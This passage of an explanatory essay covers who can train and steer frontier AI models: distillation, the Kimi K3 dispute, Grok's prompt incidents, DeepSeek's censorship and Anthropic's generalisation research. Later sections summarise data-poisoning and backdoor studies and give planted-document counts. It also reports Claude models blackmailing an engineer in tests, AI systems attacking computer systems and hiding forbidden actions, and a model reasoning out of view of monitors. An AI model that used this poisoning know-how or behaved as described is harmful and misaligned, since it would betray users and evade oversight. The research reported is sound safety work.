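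### Why followers pay less

The cost of matching a level of performance that somebody else has already reached is falling fast, even as the cost of training a frontier model rises. Hardware performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, so the hardware for a training run of fixed size gets about a third cheaper annually. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million would fall to about $12 million after three years, before any saving from better training methods.

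The price of using models has dropped even faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This bears on training only indirectly, because a developer can make a model cheap to run by spending more on training it. But it does mean that a capability doesn't stay exclusive for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier performance became available on consumer hardware within a year.

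*AI's Never Just One Thing* goes further, arguing that most AI development is much more accessible than the largest companies advertise. It relies partly on the example of specialised models, many of which match or beat the big companies' general models at commercially or scientifically useful tasks. These models are a good reason not to treat frontier training as the only kind that matters. They do less to address worries about who decides what the most widely used chatbots say, because a model that reads medical scans doesn't compete with those chatbots.

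Companies behind the frontier save on research as well as on chips. Denain and Wu say they can learn from the leaders through publications and rumours, by studying how a leading model behaves, by training on data generated with it, or simply by knowing that something can be done. If so, these companies should need fewer experiments, and final training runs should take up more of their budget. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and with only three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu draw no conclusion. The absolute sums are more informative. Z.ai spent about a twenty-third as much as OpenAI on research computing, and MiniMax about a thirty-fifth, though the accounts cover slightly different periods.

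Distillation is the most contentious of these shortcuts. A follower sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model on the answers. These answers replace work that people would otherwise do in post-training, such as writing good solutions to programming problems. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion tokens, which would cost about $650,000 at a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens.

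Twenty-six billion tokens is less than a fifth of one per cent of the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V3. Distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining. The follower still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it, and the stronger model's answers mainly improve how well the base model uses what it already knows. The follower's model may also pick up some of the leading developer's choices about tone and content, which would extend the leader's influence to a model it didn't make. The testing company Andon Labs found a hint of this in Z.ai's GLM-5, which often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, since a model could learn the same habit from the many chatbot answers that people have posted on the web.

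### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Anthropic's most powerful model, Claude Fable 5, through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). According to Kratsios, the company had broken both American export rules and the American developers' terms of service.

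The best-known reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, rather than from the company. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, quotes Xia as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that studying Fable, distilling it, and training and releasing K3 within 15 days would be a Guinness record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also objected, citing the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

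Xia's timeline is weaker than it looks. Anthropic restored access to Fable on the first of July, after the export-control suspension, but customers had been able to use the model before the suspension. Distillation also happens mostly in the last stage of training, so a developer with a finished base model could add distilled answers in much less time than it takes to train a model from scratch. The dates do weaken the strongest version of the charge, because Moonshot must have begun pretraining a model this large well before Fable was available. Fable can hardly account for most of what K3 can do.

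Kratsios's case also has problems. Only the American companies can see which accounts sent millions of suspicious requests, so a lack of public evidence doesn't show that nothing happened. Anthropic's earlier disclosure about the three Chinese developers also makes the accusation plausible, but a past campaign against Claude doesn't prove how Moonshot made this model, and the public has only Kratsios's word for the rest. Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House, but about policy, not the facts. Stan reports his view that America should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it, which would suit Nvidia's interests as a chip seller.

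The two charges also have different implications for cost. If Moonshot reached the frontier by copying, the high cost of training does little to protect the leading developers. If it needed banned servers with some of Nvidia's best chips, copying did not spare it the expense of large-scale training. Both charges may be true, in which case distillation reduced the cost of the project but it was still expensive.

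### How many can lead and how many can follow

Computing capacity is the best evidence on who can train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five developers used at the end of 2025, in H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
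| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Even the smallest of these fleets could complete Grok 4's 246-million-chip-hour training run in about 17 days if it did nothing else. In practice, much of the capacity serves customers. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, and SpaceX now rents some of its machines to Anthropic and Google. All five still have enough computing for a run of record size and the experiments that precede it.

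Five is therefore a reasonable count of the organisations that can train at the frontier. But Epoch AI chose the five before measuring them, so there could be a sixth that the table leaves out. Building one of the best models also takes people who know how to use the chips, so a count based on the quality of each company's released models could be smaller.

Many large companies and quite a few governments could pay $490 million for a single training run, so that price doesn't explain why so few organisations train frontier models. Far fewer could spend several billion dollars a year on the surrounding research and then several times as much the year after. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025. Epoch AI notes that apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every company devoted mainly to developing models, including the Chinese ones and France's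 Mistral, had annual revenue below $1 billion in late 2025. Google and Meta can fund model development from their other businesses.

The number of followers is less certain because it depends on how one measures the gap. Two companies have shown that they can get within a year of the frontier. Moonshot did so with K3, and Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading closed models on those tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though the gap may be larger or smaller in other fields. A looser count would include all six companies that Epoch AI treats as China's leading AI firms, which together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Their budgets make it plausible that most of them can follow within a year, but revenue is indirect evidence, so a count of six is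 closer to an informed guess than a finding. Neither count includes the government-backed models that CNAS surveyed, because those trained from scratch are all far behind.

On these counts, about a dozen organisations can shape the behaviour of a model at or near the frontier from the start of training. The five leaders all have American owners, and the likely followers are Chinese. A government or newspaper elsewhere that wants a model of that quality has to start with one of theirs, though fine-tuning it costs a tiny fraction of the original training.

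## How precisely developers and owners can steer their own models

A company that can train a frontier model has every tool for shaping the model's behaviour, but doesn't always get the behaviour it wants. This gap is easier to check in political answers, because some owners and governments have made clear what they want. Elon Musk complains in public when his company's chatbot, Grok, gives answers he dislikes, and DeepSeek has to comply with Chinese law. Anthropic's experiments on its own models are better controlled, but they deal with misconduct rather than politics.

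### The tools, from cheapest to most expensive

The system prompt is the easiest tool to use. An owner who wants warmer answers about the government of Ruritania can add one sentence, and can delete it just as quickly if it also affects unrelated conversations.

Choosing which sources the model retrieves costs more, because someone has to build or license a search service and decide how it ranks pages. The ranking doesn't affect answers the model gives without searching.

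Post-training on written principles takes skilled staff and computing time. The developer describes the behaviour it wants, then produces training examples that fit the description. OpenAI's description is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company reorganised the document around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. It kept an updated chain of command, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. A general value such as honesty covers cases that nobody at OpenAI thought of, but it gives the company less control over each answer than a detailed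 rule would. A rule about contested elections, for example, would make the answer on Ruritania more predictable.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models do not fully match their published intentions. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet completely reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic makes a similar admission in *Claude's Constitution*, which it treats as the final authority on Claude's character. Such documents still let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer said it wanted.

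Changing the pretraining data is the most expensive tool, because the developer has to train a new model to see the result. In June 2025 Musk announced that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on it. A cheaper way to imitate part of this effect is to take a pretrained model and train it further on artificial documents that resemble ordinary web text and discuss how the model should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with documents about a model specification, before the usual training on example conversations. What the models learned from the conversations depended partly on these documents. Two models trained on identical conversations could end up with different values if their earlier documents had discussed different specifications.

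### Grok and its owner

Grok answers questions in its own app and in public replies on X, Musk's social network. Its developer, xAI, has been part of Musk's company SpaceX since early 2026, and some reports now call it SpaceXAI.

Grok's system prompt first caused trouble in February 2025, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without approval.

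For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies to people who had asked about something else, including a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI also said that the change had bypassed its review process (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). It promised more checks on its own staff and began to publish Grok's prompts.

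The incident shows that a prompt can give one employee a lot of power over a model's behaviour but little precise control. Whoever wrote the instruction presumably wanted a particular answer to questions about South Africa. Grok inserted that answer into conversations about baseball, which made the interference obvious within hours.

Musk made the next changes openly. He had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and by 6 July xAI had instructed it to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, which summarises an investigation by the newspaper. Another new instruction was to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative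 think tank.

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness. In an apology four days later, however, the company gave a different cause, an update that had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said that Grok had then echoed users' extremist posts, and that the underlying model was not at fault. Outsiders can't check this account, but in both versions xAI had instructed Grok to be blunt and it produced Nazi content. One possible reason is that people who boast of offending the politically correct and people who post antisemitic abuse overlap on the web, so an instruction to write like the first group also makes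 the language of the second more probable.

The next model, Grok 4, came out on 9 July. When Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. The system prompt he obtained contained no instruction to do this. A few days later, xAI explained that the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage the searches. If that explanation is right, Musk's opinions affected the model's answers without anyone at the company ordering it.

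The New York Times measured the overall effect in September 2025 by comparing Grok's answers to 41 questions from an ideology survey over time. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). So xAI could shift Grok's politics within days at almost no cost, but about a third of the answers moved against Musk's stated wishes. He had more success with single answers. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised a fix by morning, and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his favourite causes, as WBUR (2025) reported.

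Other tests from the period also found that Grok's politics differed from what Musk wanted. In research described by Stanford GSB, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, according to *AI's Political Architecture* (freesystems), a newsletter by one of the researchers. Fox News reported that Musk and X later promoted Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot. But when the Washington Post tested chatbots in 2026, Grok still leaned left more often than right, as did Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets to conservatives.

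The same test is evidence against the idea that training text forces every model to lean left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93 per cent of cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent. Google may have had an easier task than Musk, who wanted a model with different opinions. Giving both sides is a matter of format, which post-training can teach with examples on any subject.

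### The same question in 479 elections

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, a different kind of test placed Grok firmly on the right. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. The prompt gave only the name of the race and ended with "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The models could search the web, and Convovo asked them each question three times. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives most of the counts in this table. GPT's Republican answers, Grok's Democratic answers and the row for anything else follow by subtraction.

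| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else, such as an independent | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent. As shares of all answers, including refusals, the figures are 75 and 66 per cent. Their picks mostly did not follow local politics. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Grok was more likely to favour a Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal, such as sexual harassment allegations.

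OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation. It said ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default, and the researchers themselves found that it declines to tell users how to vote. Grok's consumer app also declined. OpenAI's objection is fair for claims about what ordinary users see, although Parikh later got both apps to answer with simple prompts, and their recommendations largely matched his earlier results. The objection matters less for businesses that build products on the developer interface, since a news site that did so without instructions about elections might inherit the model's political lean.

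Requiring the model to name one candidate can also make a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose a model rates the Democrat higher in every race, by 51 points to 49. If it always names the candidate with the higher rating, it will choose Democrats 100 per cent of the time, just as it would if the ratings were 90 to 10. A figure of 97 per cent therefore shows that the preference is consistent, but is little evidence of how strong it is.

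It is even weaker evidence that anyone intended the preference. A model could acquire a party preference from the balance of opinion in its pretraining text, from the people who rated its answers in post-training, or from the pages that its search service ranks highly. GPT drew heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three. Grok's results included posts on X in 41 per cent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. GPT searched more for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and sometimes looked up only the Democrat, while Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Someone at either company might have wanted these patterns, but they could equally result from ordinary decisions about search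 and licensing.

A further test turned web search off and included the candidates' names in the question. In a sample of 30 races, GPT picked the Democrat in 24, picked the Republican in one and declined the rest. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", whereas Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds. Refusals followed a similar pattern across the complete set of 479 races, with Grok declining all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43. But as 林 points out, this test changed both the access to search and the wording of the question. The names and party labels may themselves have made Grok more likely to refuse, so the test can't show that search alone produced its Republican answers.

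Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens that the researchers hadn't written and could neither see nor remove. Parikh called them potential "hidden instructions". They might tell Grok how to handle politics, or just how to use its search tool. Musk has given more than $445 million to support Republicans in these elections, which gives him an obvious motive to influence Grok's answers, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch presented no evidence that donations had shaped either model's answers. GPT's preference for one party in 97 per cent of answers looks more like a failure to steer the model than a success, because it contradicts what OpenAI says it wants and risks antagonising half of the country's politicians.

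### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

China requires chatbots' output to conform to "core socialist values", and DeepSeek complies partly through measures outside the model. Wired reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's own app would begin to answer a sensitive question, then delete the text and suggest another subject. A filter that checks the output can do this without changing the weights, and it is quite precise because it leaves other answers alone.

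The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, found in a September 2025 evaluation that three DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The Commerce Department has an interest in the success of American companies, and it chose which narratives to test and what counted as misleading. Even so, the gap is large and in the direction one would expect given Chinese law. The evaluation can't distinguish what DeepSeek deliberately trained into its models from what they learned from Chinese web text.

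DeepSeek's answers on American politics look quite different. In the Washington Post's test, its V4 Pro model gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 per cent of cases, a result that resembles GPT-5.5's and that Beijing probably didn't order. Similar web text or distillation from American models could explain the resemblance. The two tests used different versions of the model and different questions, so they only tentatively suggest that DeepSeek's answers follow the state's line on subjects the state cares about and follow the training data elsewhere. If so, DeepSeek's steering was more precise than xAI's steering of Grok, but the Chinese state also asks for something narrower than Musk does. It has a list of sensitive subjects and an official position on each, and a developer can write training examples and filters for a list much more easily than it can change a model's general outlook.

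### How far training carries over

A developer can't write a training example for every situation, so its control depends on generalisation, which is whether the model behaves as intended in situations that its training didn't cover. Anthropic has studied generalisation in detail since finding that its Claude 4 models, like those of other companies, sometimes took drastic actions in fictional tests. In one test, some models acting as AI agents with access to a company's email tried to blackmail an engineer after reading that he was about to shut them down and was having an affair.

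Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this behaviour mainly to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas the tests had the model use tools. They suggest that in situations the safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The developer's training had apparently tied good conduct to a character that the model didn't always play.

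The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (some 30 million tokens) of similar scenarios in which the AI resisted temptation. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with 85 million tokens.

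Kutasov and colleagues recommend against the method for a problem as broad as this one. Training on copies of the test taught the model to pass it, but did not reduce misconduct on separate audits, in which an automated system looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. A developer that relied on this training could no longer use the test to detect a problem that was still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

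A dataset that looked much less like the test worked better. It consists of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice cut misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had, and the resulting model also did best on the separate audit. For comparison, three million tokens is about one five-millionth of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out that step, the rate of misconduct rose from about 1 to 19 per cent.

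The researchers also trained models on artificial documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers can therefore change how a model behaves in situations they never described, if they teach it reasons and character as well as correct actions.

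The method has limits that matter to an owner with other aims. After training on the constitution, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they can't rule out misconduct that their tests don't detect. They also tried to instil honesty and restraint, which have plenty of examples in the pretraining data for a model to imitate. They did not test whether the same approach could give a chatbot a consistent set of political opinions.

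Newer results suggest that developers can correct a specific fault with little computing power once they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and tested it by training a model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten faults already had public benchmarks. Political fairness is harder to correct this way because a developer would first have to decide what a fair answer is, and many users would disagree.

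Broader attempts to shape a model still often fail, even at Anthropic, which has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update, dated 3 December, also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who searched for methods that generalise and found some, because Lindsey is describing how training usually turns out.

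Developers may also find it harder to notice when their training has failed. They have relied partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before answering, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more able than earlier models to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore wants tools that examine a model's internal activity directly. Only someone with the weights can use such tools, which gives developers an advantage over their customers, but the tools are still being researched.

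## How many planted documents it takes to change a model

Someone who plants text on the web to try to change a model's behaviour has to wait for the next release to see whether it worked, whereas the developer can retrain the model and test it again. Until 2025, most researchers assumed that such an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data.

### The belief in a fixed share

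Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of the training data, or a billion tokens for every trillion the developer collects. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights and tried four attacks. Three still had a measurable effect after post-training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat confidential instructions after a trigger, and the third made it favour one product or false fact over another without any trigger. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not survive post-training. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 per cent was always the same amount of text, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the amount mattered.

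*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could cheaply gain control of a small share of some collections of captioned pictures. Their publishers distributed lists of web addresses rather than the pictures themselves, and some of the addresses had lapsed, so anyone could buy them. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, or the same share of a larger collection, COYO-700M. The paper also estimated that a vandal could have got edits to 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles into the copies that developers download before editors reversed the changes. That figure ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive users.

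In a private test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. So a very small share could already be enough in 2023, at least to cause a narrow error in a model that classifies pictures. The researchers found no signs of a real attack of this kind in the two picture collections they checked.

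### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

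The planted documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and researchers can measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to hold a conversation. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the words in a text are. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 1/0.05, or 20, and random words push it much higher. The researchers counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse by then.

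With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size. Perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the other three, according to the charts in Anthropic's account of the study. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally. One hundred documents failed at every size. The researchers tested only three quantities, so the minimum needed may be lower than 250.

The planted text made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data:

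0.0000016 × 260 billion tokens = 416,000 tokens

416,000 tokens ÷ 250 documents ≈ 1,660 tokens per document

Souly and colleagues give the average length as 1,680 tokens, and the small difference comes from rounding. A fixed share of 0.1 per cent would have meant 260 million tokens, or about 156,000 such documents. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the data for the 600-million-weight model, about 22 times their share for the larger model, but worked no better.

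Larger models learn more from each example, so a comparison between models of different sizes could hide the effect of diluting the planted text. The extra runs with half and double the data help test for this because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold while the model stays the same size. The gibberish appeared after roughly the same number of planted documents in all of these runs.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

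The way training works partly explains this. Developers update a model in steps, each based on a batch of documents, and most documents are used only once or a few times. If a batch holds B documents, one planted document contributes 1/B of one update, and k planted documents contribute k/B in total. For a given batch size, that total doesn't depend on the number of clean documents. Clean text can still undo the change later, but almost none of it contains a rare phrase, so very little of it directly contradicts what the model learned from the planted documents.

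The result would be different if every update averaged over the entire dataset of N documents. The k planted documents would then supply k/N of each update, so doubling N would halve their influence. In a fine-tuning experiment in *Pick Your Poison* (2026), doubling the clean data removed a backdoor completely when each update used all the data, but only partly when updates used small batches, as they do in practice.

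Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Planted text made up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data in different runs, but success depended on how many planted examples the model had trained on. The model needed more planted examples when many fell into the same batch, so the number of separate training updates containing them probably matters too. In fine-tuning, the researchers used a trigger that made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

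The number of planted examples needed can still be described as "near-constant". The researchers fitted a formula to their results from fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. According to the formula, using a hundred times as much clean data raises the number needed by about five. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far larger than those they tried.

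Frontier models are well outside that range. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, 57 times as many as in the largest dataset in the study. If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up about one token in 35 million, whereas poisoning 0.1 per cent of the tokens would take nearly nine million documents. Nobody has published a test at that scale, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues.

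### Harmful behaviour and further training

A planted behaviour also has to survive any later training. Souly and colleagues continued to train the language-switching models on clean text and saw the backdoor weaken slowly. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the planted text into the data, though they couldn't explain why. In fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

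Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success of the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor to below 30 per cent, and similar training nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-weight model. But the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted, and a developer that doesn't know about the German trigger has no reason to write those examples. Souly and colleagues did not put their main gibberish models through realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues did, and the gibberish behaviour survived even when planted text made up only 0.001 per cent of the data, or a million tokens.

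An attacker would gain more from a model that does something harmful on command than from one that produces gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied agents, which are models that carry out commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data and then applied a full course of clean post-training. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, a model with 4 billion weights attempted the harmful action on 93 per cent of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on about 10 per cent with another. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, reasoning that a real agent would meet the trigger many times. The models almost never misbehaved on ordinary requests.

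The result extends the earlier work by showing that a harmful behaviour can survive post-training. The behaviour also became more common as models grew. With the more effective trigger, the success rate rose from 13 per cent at 0.6 billion weights to 93 per cent at 4 billion. But all these models, like Zhang and colleagues', were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment does little to show whether the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data.

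The results from Hu and colleagues also suggest caution about the figure of 250. When they reduced the poison to 2,500 shorter documents, the weaker trigger's success rate fell to 1.4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a matching model at the full dose. The exact percentage is unreliable because it comes from a single run, and another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8 per cent. Still, the 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the poison that reliably produced gibberish in the 13-billion-weight model. Harmful actions that must survive post-training seem to need far more planted text, at least at this size of model.

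### Changing opinions without a trigger

A trigger wouldn't help someone who wants chatbots to call Ruritania a democracy, because ordinary users wouldn't type it. The planted text has to change the answer to ordinary questions, and the training data usually contains plenty of other text relevant to those.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models prefer one company to its rival, such as Boeing to Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and measured how often each gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5 per cent of the time without poisoned data. This rose to 63.7 per cent with 0.001 per cent of its data poisoned, and to 71.5 per cent with 0.1 per cent poisoned.

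Most of the shift disappeared in post-training, although that training did not target it. In the largest model, an increase of two or three percentage points remained. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the largest about 14 per cent. This is the opposite of Hu and colleagues' finding that harmful triggers work better in larger models, and it suggests that results about triggers do not reliably predict effects on opinions.

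The figures also allow a rough check of whether the amount of planted text matters, or only its share of the training data. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per weight, so 0.01 per cent of the 65-million-weight model's data and 0.001 per cent of the 709-million-weight model's data are both between 260,000 and 285,000 tokens. Before post-training, preferences shifted by 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger, despite the tenfold difference in share. The shifts differed more in a similar pair of models with 150 million and 1.3 billion weights, at 16.0 and 11.2 points for somewhat over 500,000 tokens each. Even for opinions, the amount of planted text seems to matter a good deal during pretraining.

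In one fine-tuning experiment, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used innocuous-looking examples to give models a general fondness for a person, country or religion. A set of 5,000 examples with 2,000 poisoned had about the same effect as a set of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned. Both sets were 40% poisoned, though the second had twice as many poisoned examples. The researchers note the contrast with Souly and colleagues. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the stage of training and the very high share of poison here, so they don't show that opinions always follow the share.

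General damage to a model is a third kind of effect. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with larger shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share, ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

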